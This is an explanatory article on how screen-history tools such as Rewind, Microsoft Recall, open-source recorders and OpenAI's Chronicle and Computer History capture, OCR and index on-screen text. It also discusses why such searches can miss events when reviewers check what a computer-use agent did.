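# Searching screen recordings by the text that appeared on screen

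## What a searchable screen history is

A screen history is a sequence of timestamped images of a computer's screen, called snapshots, that someone keeps in order to search later. Rewind and Microsoft's Recall are the best-known programs that keep such a history for ordinary users. Users usually search the history by typing some words, and they get back the snapshots in which those words appeared.

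Suppose someone remembers reading the phrase "FY24 earnings" a few weeks ago but has forgotten whether it was in an email, a slide or a web page. She types the phrase into Recall. According to Windows Central's *What is Windows Recall?*, the program finds every instance of the phrase that appeared on screen, along with close matches, which may share only one word with the query, and looser matches on related subjects. She recognises the right slide in the results and opens that snapshot. She doesn't need to know which application showed the phrase or whether anyone saved the file.

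### From the screen to a search result

Five steps lie behind that search: capture, read, index, query and jump.

The program first stores snapshots of the screen at a regular capture interval, the time between one image and the next. According to Microsoft, Recall takes one every five seconds as long as the screen differs from the previous snapshot, and stores and analyses the images on the user's own PC. *StreamEmbed* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on indexing screenshots as they arrive, estimates that one image every five seconds over eight hours a day comes to 2.1 million a year. That is too many to scroll through to find a single slide.

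A snapshot is only a grid of coloured dots, so the program next has to extract the text from it. Optical character recognition (OCR) software does this by turning the text in an image into characters. Many applications also pass their text to the operating system so that screen readers can speak it aloud to blind users, and a recording program can collect this accessibility text directly instead of using OCR. OCR works on any visible text but misreads some of it. Accessibility text comes from the application itself, so there is nothing to misread, but some applications don't supply any.

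The program then builds an index. A text index lists the snapshots that contain each word or character sequence, much like the index at the back of a book. The entry for "earnings" might list snapshots 212, 213 and 90,417. Another kind of index stores an embedding of each snapshot, which is a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar meanings lie close together. Ko and colleagues give an example of a question that calls for embeddings: "Which paper had the pink and blue Pareto frontier curves I saw last week?" The word "pink" probably didn't appear on that screen, so a text index wouldn't help.

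A program with a text index looks up each word the user typed and, in the simplest design, returns the snapshots that contain all of them. A program with embeddings converts the query into a list of numbers and returns the snapshots whose numbers are closest. Recall matches on more than the literal words. Microsoft's *How to use Recall (preview)* lists using exact file names as a common mistake and advises people to describe what they remember instead, as in "budget spreadsheet I worked on last week". This suits someone who remembers the gist better than someone who wants to know whether a particular figure was ever on screen.

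The last step is to jump from a search result to its place on a timeline. Every snapshot has a time, so the user can open a result and move backwards or forwards to see what came before and after. Much of the value probably lies here, because a matching line of text is often ambiguous on its own, and the screens on either side usually make clear what was going on.

A screen history can also come from a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anyone who runs one can record and index its screen by the same five steps. The agent's software can keep an action log, which records its clicks, keystrokes and other commands separately from the images. A snapshot shows that an email address was on screen, but finding out whether the agent typed it or scrolled past it requires the action log or a careful look at the neighbouring snapshots.

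### Where the idea came from

People usually trace the idea to the memex, a desk that Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945, which would hold all of a person's books, records and letters and let him consult them quickly. Dumais, Cutrell and colleagues built a working version of part of it at Microsoft Research, described in *Stuff I've Seen* (2003). They reasoned that office work consists largely of going back to things. Earlier studies had found that between 58% and 81% of web page visits were returns to a page the person had already seen. So they put email, web pages, documents and appointments into one text index on the user's own machine. The system indexed the items themselves rather than snapshots of the screen.

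Dumais and colleagues logged searches by 234 Microsoft employees over six weeks in 2002, and the logs are still a good description of how people look for things they half remember. Queries averaged 1.59 words, shorter than web search queries at the time, and a quarter included a person's name. Users sorted results by date far more often than by relevance score (5,037 queries against 2,038), which makes sense if people remember roughly when they saw something and can recognize it on sight. They ran more than 8,000 searches and opened nearly 2,500 items, but the team could not tell how many of the remaining searches had failed and how many had succeeded because the preview showed the answer.

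Stuff I've Seen needed a separate piece of software for each source and file format, and it missed whatever a person had read but never stored. Laadan, Baratto and colleagues (2007) built *DejaView* at Columbia University for Linux. It recorded everything the desktop displayed and indexed the text. They rejected OCR as too slow and inaccurate for ordinary screen contents, so DejaView collected accessibility text, which also gave the name of the application, the window in focus and whether a string was, say, a menu item or a link. Some PDF viewers supplied no such text, so DejaView could record what they displayed but couldn't search it.

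Each time some text changed, DejaView indexed all the text then on the desktop, not only the new part. To explain why, Laadan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to find when she started reading a paper, but remembers only that a certain web page was open at the time. An index of first appearances would have recorded the web page and the paper at different times, with nothing to connect them. Because DejaView indexed all the text each time, she can search for times when both were visible. She can also limit a search to one application, a range of dates or the window in focus.

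A DejaView search finds the times at which the query holds, then returns a screenshot for each. If the words stayed on screen for a while, the user gets the first and last screenshots of that period and can play the recording between them. On recordings of real desktop use, searches took about 20 milliseconds. Laadan and colleagues measured only speed and left the relevance of the results to a later user study, so the paper is evidence that such a search is feasible and fast, but not about how often it finds the right moment. To limit the privacy risk, they recorded the user's input only through its effects on the display, so in the terms above, DejaView had a screen history but no action log.

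By 2010 "lifelogging", the attempt to capture as much of a person's life as possible, had produced many prototypes but very few regular users. Critics who drew on the psychology of memory asked what the recordings were for. They wanted designers to find the situations in which people's memory fails and record for those, rather than simply record more. They saw a stored image as a cue that may prompt a memory, not as the memory itself. They also pointed to experiments in which people ignored an accurate record whenever they felt they could remember unaided or looking it up took too long.

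Some of the evidence behind this critique has little to do with screen text. In one study, people named the objects in their homes that carried memories for them, and fewer than 2% of the objects were digital, but that finding is about keepsakes rather than searching for a lost web page. The finding that people seldom used desktop search is a stronger objection. However, Dumais and colleagues found that people used their search system on 84% of the working days they had it installed, though these were Microsoft employees trying a Microsoft prototype. The call for selectivity also persists. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that Microsoft is testing an app called Project Pantheon that saves only what the user picks.

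The critique assumes that the person searching the record also lived through it. It is much weaker when someone is checking another person's work, because the checker doesn't remember the work and can't know in advance which moments will matter.

### Re-finding and reviewing

These systems were all designed for re-finding, which means looking for something one remembers seeing. *ScreenTrack* (Hu and Lee, 2020) describes a shopper who has forgotten both the name of a daybed and the site that sold it, and who goes back through screenshots of that evening until she recognises the picture. She needs only one correct result, and she can dismiss each wrong one at a glance. Because she remembers the daybed, she also knows when a search has failed. She can then try another word or date, or give up and shop again.

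A reviewer, by contrast, checks what someone else did, and increasingly what an agent did. Ko and colleagues describe an emerging way of working in which agents carry out tasks and humans verify them afterwards. The reviewer might ask "did the agent ever open the payroll file?" or "where did the amount 4,800 appear?" She wasn't watching, so she can't tell from memory when a result is missing. She may need every occurrence rather than one. If the search returns nothing, she is likely to conclude that the event didn't happen.

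An empty result has other explanations, though, and it looks the same to the reviewer in every case. A confirmation box that was open for two seconds can fall between snapshots taken five seconds apart. OCR may have read 4,800 as 4,300. The screen may have shown "4.8k", or the agent may have taken the action with a command that displayed nothing.

The best evidence on how badly people judge what their searches miss long predates screen recording. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM system that held about 40,000 documents, some 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for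 as many further searches as they liked, and a request closed only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from.

For the 40 requests they measured, the searches had found on average 20% of the relevant documents. That figure is an upper limit, because they sampled only the parts of the collection where missed documents seemed likely to be. About 79% of the documents the searches returned were relevant, which largely explains the lawyers' confidence, since they saw mostly good results and couldn't see what the searches had missed.

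The causes were ordinary differences in wording and spelling. People who wrote about the accident at the centre of the case called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and those who might have been to blame were the most likely to use the softer words. Others wrote "guage" for "gauge". Blair and Maron also show how the losses multiply. If a searcher has a 0.6 chance of thinking of a given word, and a relevant document has a 0.7 chance of containing it, the chance that this word finds the document is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a second word, the same calculation might give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the searcher requires both words, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding the document drops to 0.42 × 0.30, or about 0.13. Requiring more words makes the list of results shorter and easier to read, but it also excludes relevant documents.

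This applies only partly to a screen history. The lawyers were searching for subjects, which people can describe in endless ways. A reviewer who has an account number doesn't have to guess the wording, so the probability that she chooses the right search term is close to 1, and her odds should be much better than theirs. But the number must also have reached the index in the form she types. Capture gaps, OCR errors and format differences all make that less likely, and she can't see these failures, just as the lawyers couldn't see the documents they had missed.

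Tests of screen search so far mostly measure re-finding, even on recordings of agents. Ko and colleagues built a set of more than 10,000 questions over the screen histories of two people and one agent, and labelled each question with the recordings that answer it, so every question has something to find. A high score on such a test suggests that search would work well for the shopper looking for the daybed. It doesn't measure how often a reviewer who gets no results would be right to conclude that the agent never touched the payroll file.

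## What Rewind, Recall and the open-source tools record and index

Rewind, Recall and the free programs modelled on them capture the screen in much the same way but differ considerably in what they keep. Most keep all the text that OCR found. Recall also indexes snapshots by meaning, and two features that OpenAI released in 2026 delete the raw record within days and keep written summaries. A summary may be enough to find a lost slide, but it may well omit details that a reviewer needs, such as whether the figure 4,800 was ever on screen.

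### Rewind

Rewind, a Mac app released in November 2022, recorded the screen and sound all day. It ran only on Macs with Apple's own processors because it used features of those chips to limit the load on the computer, according to 9to5Mac's *‘Rewind AI’ records everything you do on your Mac*. In the launch announcement on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, the makers said Rewind used OCR and functions built into macOS to index every word on the screen. Users therefore didn't have to connect it to Gmail, Dropbox or Slack, whereas Stuff I've Seen had needed separate software for each source.

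Glama's *Rewind.ai Database Schema* is a third-party description of how the app stored this data, worked out from the code of a tool that reads Rewind's files. Rewind kept the text in an encrypted SQLite database of about 55 tables. SQLite is a small database engine that keeps a whole database in a single file, and most screen recorders of this kind use it. Rewind stored the snapshots in video files, in folders arranged by date.

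When a user searches for the name of a supplier she saw in an email, the text index leads to the stored text of one snapshot, and a linking table gives that snapshot's number. The snapshot's row holds its time, its video file and its position in that video, so Rewind can open the video at the right image. The database also stores the application, the window title and, for a browser, the web address. It stores a rectangle for each piece of text so that the app can mark the name on the image.

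A reviewer could use all of this too. But none of the tables that Glama documents records clicks or keystrokes, so Rewind, like DejaView, had a screen history but no action log.

Video suits screen recordings because consecutive screens are usually almost identical, and video compression mostly stores the changes. Rewind's makers advertised compression of "up to 3,750x", and their example of 10.5 GB of raw recording shrinking to 2.8 MB matches that ratio. Users, though, needed to know how much disk the app filled in a month. According to a reply from Rewind that a user posted in the Quantified Self forum thread *Screen recording software that captures your computer/browser history so you forget nothing*, the average is 14 GB a month for the screen alone, with audio extra. The Sweet Setup's *A First Look at Rewind AI* reports 24 GB used in exactly two months. Asplund's *Apple vs. Limitless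 vs. Gong* gives about 11 GB a month per user.

These figures agree fairly well, and they suggest that compression of 3,750 times is a favourable case. An uncompressed image of a 2880 × 1800 screen takes about 21 MB. If Rewind stored one every two seconds, eight hours a day, for 22 working days, the raw images would total about 6.6 TB, and fitting them into 14 GB would require compression of about 470 times. The interval and hours are assumptions, and a larger monitor would raise the ratio, but the 3,750 figure probably describes a period when little on the screen changed.

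The makers also promised "years of recordings" on even the smallest drive Apple sold, which was somewhat exaggerated. That drive held 256 GB, enough for about 18 months at 14 GB a month if it stored nothing else.

Two users reported that Rewind drained their batteries quickly, though its website described the load as "virtually imperceptible". Numeric Citizen lost around 10% of the battery per hour on a MacBook Air, double the usual rate (*Rewinding 30 Days of My Experience with Rewind for Mac*). venatir got three hours from a large MacBook Pro that should have lasted more than twelve (*Extracting Your Own Data From Rewind.ai's Encrypted Vault*). Neither report is a benchmark, but constant OCR and video encoding would explain both.

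venatir wrote a replacement that takes only screenshots (and sound, if the user wants it) on battery power, and leaves OCR and indexing until the laptop is plugged in. This saves power, but the day's text isn't searchable until then, so an empty result in the meantime means very little.

Search also got worse as the history grew. *Creating my own Rewind alternative* describes using Rewind daily since 2022 and keeping a year of recordings. Searches were often slow or crashed the app. venatir had 54 GB of Rewind data besides about 400 GB of video and audio. If the 54 GB was mostly the database, as seems likely, the searchable text alone took up a lot of space.

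Rewind later added a chat feature that answered questions about the history. According to The Decoder's *Rewind AI wants to be your AI memory with a no-snoop promise*, it searched on the Mac for the most relevant moments and sent only the text from those moments to OpenAI's GPT-4. The same daily user thought the chat often missed things and went back to plain search.

By 2024 the company had renamed itself Limitless and turned to recording meetings, partly through a wearable microphone called the Pendant. Rewind no longer received updates, although by Asplund's figures it brought in $2.1 million of the company's $2.2 million in annual recurring revenue. Meta then bought the company, and Siroker (2025) announced in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* that Rewind's latest update would disable all screen and audio capture from 19 December 2025.

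Rewind no longer records anything. Its earlier recordings are in files on users' own disks, and anyone with the database password can query them with standard SQLite tools. Getting the password is difficult; venatir had to use a debugger, and found that Rewind had two separate layers of encryption.

### Recall

In 2024, when Recall's files were still unencrypted, outsiders first saw how it stored its history. Willison asked what was "AI" about the product in *My Twitter thread figuring out the AI features in Microsoft's Recall*, and the answers showed that Recall took screenshots of the full desktop and processed each one in two ways. OCR extracted the text, and a model similar to CLIP, which can compare pictures with written descriptions, turned the image into an embedding. A search for "blue dress" could therefore find a picture of one even if neither word was on screen. Recall stored the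 text and the embeddings in SQLite databases.

Some table names suggested that Recall used DiskANN, a Microsoft library that finds the nearest embeddings in a collection on disk. msandbu's *How does Windows Recall work?* identified a database called ukg.db, which linked the extracted text to its screenshot, and a folder called ImageStore, which held the images.

msandbu and Willison disagree about whether Recall used a language model to read the text. msandbu thought it used Phi Silica, a small language model that Microsoft made for Windows. Willison concluded that Recall used no language model, and cited a Microsoft engineer who had confirmed that it didn't use Phi-3 or Phi-3 Vision, which are from the same family. Willison's account is better supported. It also means that the 2024 version of Recall could return a snapshot but couldn't answer a question about one.

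Microsoft now describes Recall's index as a vector database, meaning a store of embeddings, and encrypts both the index and the snapshots. Users search text and images in ordinary language. Microsoft's description for administrators leaves unclear whether a plain text index still exists beside the embeddings. Windows Central reports that a search returns every instance of a phrase as well as looser matches, which suggests that Recall still matches literal text. Literal matching matters when searching for numbers, because most embedding models give 4,800 and 4,300 nearly the same embedding.

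Recall does all its analysis on the PC, so it needs fairly new hardware. It runs only on what Microsoft calls Copilot+ PCs, with 16 GB of memory, eight logical processors, 256 GB of storage and a neural processing unit (a chip for running AI models) capable of 40 trillion operations a second. Turning Recall on requires 50 GB of free space, and it stops saving snapshots when free space falls below 25 GB.

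How far back a Recall search can reach depends on the size of the disk. By default, Windows gives Recall 25 GB on a 256 GB drive, 75 GB on a 512 GB drive and 150 GB on a drive of 1 TB or more, and deletes the oldest snapshots when the space is full. At one snapshot every five seconds, an eight-hour day produces at most 5,760 snapshots. Assuming 100 KB per snapshot, 25 GB would last about 43 of these days and 150 GB about 260. The span will be longer for people whose screens change less. Companies can also set a fixed limit of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days.

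Recall doesn't record sound or continuous video, and it skips private browsing in supported browsers. It also saves no snapshots of sessions in several of Microsoft's remote desktop programs, including the one that displays local virtual machines. People often run computer-use agents in virtual machines to protect their own files, so someone who watched an agent through one of these programs would find none of its work in Recall.

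Recall is a poor fit for checking other people's work because each user has to opt in, and administrators can neither turn on saving for someone else nor look at the snapshots. On company-managed devices, Recall is absent unless the company allows it. Users in the European Economic Area can export their snapshots, with times and some information about the open applications, to another program they trust, and could then re-index the text with different software. On managed devices, they can export only if the administrator permits it. As of January 2026, Microsoft still labelled Recall a preview.

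### The open-source recorders

Retrace is an open-source Mac app whose design is close to Rewind's. It captures the screen every two seconds by default (users can choose anything from one second to sixty) and drops duplicates. Vision, the text recognition software built into macOS, then extracts the text from each remaining image in 200 to 500 milliseconds. Retrace stores the text in a SQLite text index and the images in compressed video files. A search of the index typically takes under 100 milliseconds, and the user can open a matching image in a timeline with the search term highlighted.

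Those timings also show why such tools drain batteries. At one image every two seconds, OCR alone runs 10% to 25% of the time, unless many of the images are duplicates. Capturing an image every second would double that.

Retrace needs an Apple Silicon Mac with macOS 13 or later. It can import old Rewind recordings, which makes it an obvious choice for former Rewind users, but it uses much more storage than Rewind did, at 50 to 70 GB a month. Its developers are aiming for 15 to 20 GB, which would still be more than Rewind's average.

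An older project, rem, works in much the same way. It takes a screenshot every two seconds, stores video recordings beside a SQLite database, and shows search results as thumbnails. Clicking a thumbnail opens the timeline at that moment, and scrolling left or right moves along it. A button copies the text of recent screens as a prompt for a language model, which in a small way anticipated what OpenAI later tried. The original repository was labeled "very alpha" in 2024, so rem is probably a poor choice for anyone who wants a dependable record.

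OpenRewind, a fork of OpenRecall, also takes a screenshot every two seconds and periodically packs the screenshots into video. Its alpha version runs only on Apple Silicon Macs, and its developers still planned to switch to the OCR built into each operating system.

OpenRewind can leave its own window out of the screenshots. A recorder that captures its own search page will also index the queries typed there. A reviewer who searched for "Hartwell" on Monday and again on Tuesday would then find her Monday search among the results, and might mistake it for evidence that the agent had handled the name.

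Screenpipe, the most widely usable of these tools, records screen and sound on macOS, Windows and Linux. Screenpipe's *the open source rewind ai alternative* estimates storage use at 20 to 30 GB a month. An early screenpipe newsletter announced that the program would use the OCR built into macOS and Windows, and would store each line's text position and a confidence score, which is the OCR software's estimate of how likely it is to have read the line correctly.

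If a reviewer's search for an account number returns nothing, she could check the lines with low OCR confidence scores before concluding that the number was never on screen. The same newsletter announced a search by unique text, which removes repeated matches. This makes results easier to scan, but it could hide repetitions she needs to see, such as an agent entering the same payment twice.

### OpenAI's Chronicle and Computer History

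In April 2026 OpenAI released Chronicle, a feature that let Codex, its coding agent, learn from the screen what a user had been working on without being told each time. OpenAI intended the record mainly for its software to read, with search by the user as a side benefit. According to the feature's documentation, *Chronicle*, the program temporarily saved screen captures on the user's Mac. It periodically started a background Codex session and gave it selected images, OCR text, times and local file paths. OpenAI's servers processed these, and the session wrote a summary, which Chronicle stored on the Mac as an unencrypted Markdown text file. While running, Chronicle deleted captures older than six hours.

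After those six hours, only the summaries remained. Users could read and edit them or ask Codex to search them, but a summary contains only the details the model selected. If a user looked at twenty invoices, the summary might record that she reviewed invoices from suppliers but omit all the amounts.

OpenAI partly addressed this. When a file, Slack thread or dashboard was a better source, Codex used the memory to identify it and then read it directly. This works as long as the source still exists and hasn't changed. It fails for a confirmation page that appeared once or a message that someone later deleted, which are cases where people most want a recording.

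Chronicle was a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Macs, and OpenAI didn't offer it in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. It used up subscribers' allowances quickly because agents processed the images in the background.

OpenAI has since replaced it with Computer History, which arrived in August 2026 and stores no images. It records what the user does, such as clicks, typing and switches between apps. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, based on a few hours of use, reports that the software writes a summary every ten minutes with a time, a list of the apps and a detailed account of what happened. OpenAI deletes the underlying event files after 48 hours, and the summaries stay on the Mac. The feature is off by default and available to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers.

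One of these summaries, written while the MacStories writer was working on the article, was just under 700 words long. It named the document he was editing and the colleague he was messaging. It also noted that he had queued a screenshot for upload, but that there was no sign of the upload finishing. That distinction would be useful to a reviewer, and a single snapshot often wouldn't show it.

The same entry mentions a web page that showed one queued item and a button labelled "Upload 1", so the events must include some of the text on screen, even without images. Accessibility text is the likely source. But a click on a button can record its label without the rest of the page, so a number that the user only read may not be recorded.

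Computer History is better suited than Chronicle to showing what someone did, but less suited to showing what they saw. In its first 48 hours it resembles an action log without a screen history, the reverse of Rewind. After that, a search depends on the wording of the summaries. An eight-hour day produces up to 48 summaries, or more than 30,000 words if they are all as long as those MacStories saw, but no images remain to check them against. MacStories got correct answers to questions about the day's work and about a conversation, which is encouraging but far too little evidence to show how often the summaries leave things out.

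### What each tool can find again

The table sets the tools side by side as they stood in 2026. "Exact text" means the characters as OCR read them, errors included.

| Tool | What it captures | What remains searchable | Runs on | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind | Screen and sound | Exact text, for as long as the user chose to keep it | Apple Silicon Macs | Capture disabled since 19 December 2025 |
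| Recall | Screen, every five seconds if it has changed | Text and images, by wording and by meaning, until space runs out | Copilot+ PCs | In use; still a preview in January 2026 |
| Retrace | Screen, every two seconds by default | Exact text | Apple Silicon Macs | In development |
| rem | Screen, every two seconds | Exact text | Macs | Early test version |
| OpenRewind | Screen, every two seconds | Mainly a timeline of screenshots | Apple Silicon Macs | Early test version |
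| screenpipe | Screen and sound | Exact text, with position and OCR confidence | macOS, Windows, Linux | In use |
| Chronicle | Screen | Images for six hours, then summaries | Macs | Retired |
| Computer History | Clicks, typing and app switches | Events for 48 hours, then summaries | Macs | In use since August 2026 |
| Project Pantheon | Only what the user saves | The saved items | Windows | In testing |

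Suppose someone glanced at an invoice number in a browser in March and needs to find it in June. Retrace or screenpipe should find it if OCR read the number correctly and she has kept the recordings. Recall has a fair chance of finding it if her drive is large. Chronicle would have deleted the image the same day, so the number would survive only if the model had copied it into a summary. Computer History might never have recorded it, because she didn't type or click it.

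If a user remembers only that an invoice had a green logo, she can search for it by appearance in Recall. With a tool that indexes only text, she would need a word from the invoice or a date from which to start scrolling.

Project Pantheon, called Context Vault in some reports, is the Microsoft test app that Huculak described. It would find the invoice only if she had thought to save it in March. Because it doesn't capture the screen all day, it avoids much of what people disliked about Recall and keeps a smaller, less cluttered index. That may be enough for someone who collects useful pages as she works.

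Saving only selected screens would be of little help in checking an agent, because the reviewer can't know in advance which ones to save. Leaving the choice to the agent wouldn't solve the problem, since an agent that entered the wrong account number without noticing would have no reason to save that screen.

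## Capturing the screen and reading its text

A search for an amount can succeed only if a snapshot shows the amount and the program reads its characters correctly. Whether a snapshot shows the amount depends mostly on the capture interval.

### How often to take a snapshot

If a recorder takes a snapshot every five seconds and the notice "Payment sent" stays on screen for two, the recorder has a 40% chance of catching it, because the notice is visible for two of the five seconds in which a snapshot could fall. In general, a recorder that takes a snapshot every D seconds has a min(1, d/D) chance of catching text that stays on screen for d seconds. A recorder with a two-second interval would always catch this notice.

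A reviewer who counts notices will therefore usually undercount. If an agent makes three payments and each shows a notice for two seconds, a recorder that captures the screen every five seconds catches all three notices only 6% of the time (0.4³) and misses all three 22% of the time (0.6³).

These figures depend on notices appearing at random times relative to the snapshots, which is a reasonable assumption for a person's work. If an agent takes a step roughly every five seconds, its steps could stay in sync with the snapshots, and the recorder might then capture nearly every notice or nearly none.

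Shorter intervals take more computing time. Over an eight-hour day, shortening the interval from five seconds to one raises the maximum number of snapshots from 5,760 to 28,800. Ko and colleagues measured 0.34 seconds of OCR per snapshot on a Mac with an M2 Pro chip, which means up to 33 minutes of OCR a day at five seconds and 2 hours 43 minutes at one second. Computing an embedding from the full image took 2.33 seconds, so a program that did this every two seconds would fall further behind with each snapshot.

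More accurate OCR can be slower still. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source OCR system from the Chinese company Baidu that comes in three sizes. On an Apple M4 chip, the largest took at least 5.55 seconds per image, too slow to keep up with a snapshot every five seconds. On a data-centre graphics chip, it took 0.29 seconds. The smallest took as little as 0.35 seconds on the M4, but was 71.2% accurate on images of screens, compared with 82.5% for the largest.

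A recorder can take a snapshot whenever the screen changes instead of at fixed intervals. It then uses almost no resources while the screen is idle, and it captures even a brief notice if it detects the change.

Detecting changes in a screen recording is difficult. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people check an AI system's answers, and an appendix describes attempts to turn recordings of participants' screens into text. The researchers' first change detector compared the pixels of pairs of frames and kept at most one change per second. On three twenty-minute recordings that they had annotated by hand, it found between 55% and 88% of the changes, but only 21% to 32% of the changes it flagged were real.

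For a search index, false alarms waste only storage and OCR time, so missed changes are the bigger problem. The detector targeted large differences, such as a new tab or a scrolled page. Small notices in the corner change far fewer pixels, so a detector like this would probably miss them more often.

The software that runs a computer-use agent also passes on every click and keystroke, so it can take a snapshot before and after each one. This records a form just as the agent submitted it, which is often what a reviewer wants to see. Snapshots timed this way miss anything that appears while the agent waits, such as an error message three seconds after the click. If the software takes the second snapshot too soon, it may capture a page that is still loading. Adding a snapshot every few seconds would capture most of what is missed, but would also produce more duplicates.

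### Skipping duplicate snapshots

Most of a screen stays the same from one snapshot to the next. Ko and colleagues divided the screenshots from their agent's history into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. Only 24% of the blocks were new; the rest matched a neighbouring block or hadn't changed in the previous five seconds. Recorders therefore commonly drop snapshots that look like the one before. This is safe only if the comparison can detect a change in a single digit.

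In their second attempt, Recchia and colleagues used average hashing. This method shrinks each frame to 8 × 8 squares, converts it to grey and calculates the average brightness. Each square then gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter than the average. These 64 bits form the frame's fingerprint, and the program drops a frame if its fingerprint is identical to the previous frame's.

On a 1280 × 720 screen, each of the 64 squares averages 14,400 pixels. Changing a displayed 4,800 to 4,300 might turn 40 of those pixels from black to white. That raises the square's brightness by at most 40 × 255 / 14,400, or about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. The square's bit flips only if its brightness was within about 0.7 of the average. Otherwise the fingerprint stays the same and the program drops the frame.

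The method made sense for Recchia and colleagues, who wanted to know which pages people visited and what they read there. But it could cause serious errors on a payment form. If an agent types 4,800 and then corrects it to 4,300, the recorder might keep the frame showing 4,800 and drop the one showing 4,300, the amount the agent sent.

A safer test compares the images at full size and keeps a snapshot if any pixel has changed by more than a small tolerance. Ko and colleagues use such a rule, with a tolerance of 8 levels out of 255, to decide which blocks of the screen their system must process again. A changed digit in black text easily exceeds this tolerance, but so does a blinking cursor or a clock. Most of their screenshots show a clock, so a recorder that used this rule would have to ignore that part of the screen or store many nearly identical snapshots.

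Merging similar text can lose a digit in the same way. Recchia and colleagues treated web addresses as the same if they were at least 97% similar, which smoothed over small transcription errors. But two addresses of 34 characters or more that differ in one character also meet that threshold. Addresses often end in an invoice or order number, so the program could treat two different invoices as the same one.

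### How OCR turns pixels into text

A modern OCR system first has to find the text. In PP-OCRv6, one model marks the areas that probably contain text and draws a box around each line. If it misses a line, no later step can recover it.

A second model then reads each box. The program scales the line to a height of 48 pixels, and the model assigns a character or a blank to each narrow slice of it. The program merges neighbouring slices with the same character and then removes the blanks. Slices read as 4, 4, blank, 8, 0, blank, 0 become 4800. If the model misses the blank between the two zeros, the result is 480, which is an equally plausible amount.

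Small differences in the box around a line can change the recognized text. Zhang and colleagues cropped the same lines with tighter and looser margins. The largest PP-OCRv6 model produced identical text from every crop for 75% of the lines, and the larger of its two predecessors did so for 55%.

Many systems then use knowledge of the language to correct the recognized text, for example by comparing it with a dictionary or a statistical model of the language. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, does the reading and correction together.

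Finally, the program has to order the lines, usually from top to bottom and left to right. This is easy on a page of prose, but in a table or a form, the order can separate "Total" from the amount beside it. Order matters for exact-phrase searches and for anyone who reads the extracted text without opening the image, but not for single-word searches.

In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) measured how much an agent's success depends on the order in which a screen's contents are listed. They trained agents on text lists of what simulated phone apps showed, then had a small vision-language model produce the lists from screenshots instead. When they gave an agent a correct list in the order the vision-language model would have used, its success rate fell by 21.8 percentage points. Order would probably matter less to a person searching a screen history, who can look at the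 image.

### Why screens are difficult to read

OCR engines do very well on clean scanned pages. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) reports 97% to 98% character accuracy for Tesseract, a long-established open-source engine, and attributes most of the errors that strong engines still make to characters that look alike, such as 0 and O. Even at that accuracy, many long account numbers would contain at least one wrong digit. Screens add other difficulties.

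Icons can cause errors because OCR software tries to turn every shape into a character. Heidarysafa, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *From Videos to URLs*, extracted the addresses of visited websites from recordings of participants' screens. The OCR output included an extra character where a padlock appeared beside a secure address, as well as text from other windows. Before running Tesseract, they cropped each image to the address bar, enlarged it to three times its size, removed noise and sharpened the edges. They then corrected the output using rules for how web addresses can be written.

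Small text loses the most legibility when a recorder shrinks the image to save space. A digit 12 pixels high is only 6 pixels high at half size, which is too few to clearly distinguish an 8 from a 3. Enlarging the image again gives the OCR software more pixels but can't restore the lost detail. Zhang and colleagues measured how well PP-OCRv6 located text at different scales. Its score, which combines the share of text found with the share of detected boxes that were correct, fell from 89.7% at full size to 85.0% at half size and 76.3% at about a third. These figures cover only locating text, and accuracy in reading individual digits probably falls faster.

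Video compression blurs fine strokes too, especially in coloured text, because most video formats store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Heidarysafa and colleagues blamed video quality for most of the addresses they got wrong. A recorder can largely avoid the problem by running OCR before it compresses the images, but anyone who later runs better OCR software on the stored video will have only the blurred version.

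When windows overlap, OCR software may join half a line from a spreadsheet to half a line from the email in front of it, because it reads whatever is visible. Ko and colleagues point out that the extracted text mixes the relevant words with menu labels and text from other windows, and omits details that only the image shows, such as which option the user has selected.

A window or the edge of a field can also cut a word or number short. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025) includes a video frame where partly hidden text showed as "BASE". Claude returned "Baseline" and Gemini "BASELINE", while the conventional engine EasyOCR returned "BaK 6Lt". The EasyOCR result looks wrong, but "Baseline" could pass for text that was on the screen. These are early 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But even perfect OCR will return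 480 if a field is too narrow to show the last digit of 4800.

### Language correction, codes and numbers

If OCR software misreads "problem" as "prob1em", a correction step can restore the word so that a search for it succeeds. Correction usually helps with ordinary prose, but it can also change unusual text that the software read correctly. For example, it may change the part number "B0LT-5", which contains a zero, to "BOLT-5", and a search for the true part number will then fail.

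*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such rewriting happens. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean web text, rendered the pages as images and gave them to 15 systems. In one version they scrambled the letters inside words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Because they had made the changes themselves, they knew exactly what each page showed.

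On the English pages, Tesseract misread 0.69% of the scrambled words and never restored the original spelling. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, misread 3.95%, and in 31% of those errors it restored the original word. olmOCR, a vision-language model built for reading documents, misread 4.81% and restored the original word in 59% of those errors. Gemini 3 Flash misread 0.60% and restored none, so not every vision-language model corrects scrambled words.

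The 59% must be a share of the errors, not of all scrambled words as the paper says in places, because the total error rate is below 5%. olmOCR therefore restored about 3% of the scrambled words. These errors are few but hard to spot, because the output looks normal.

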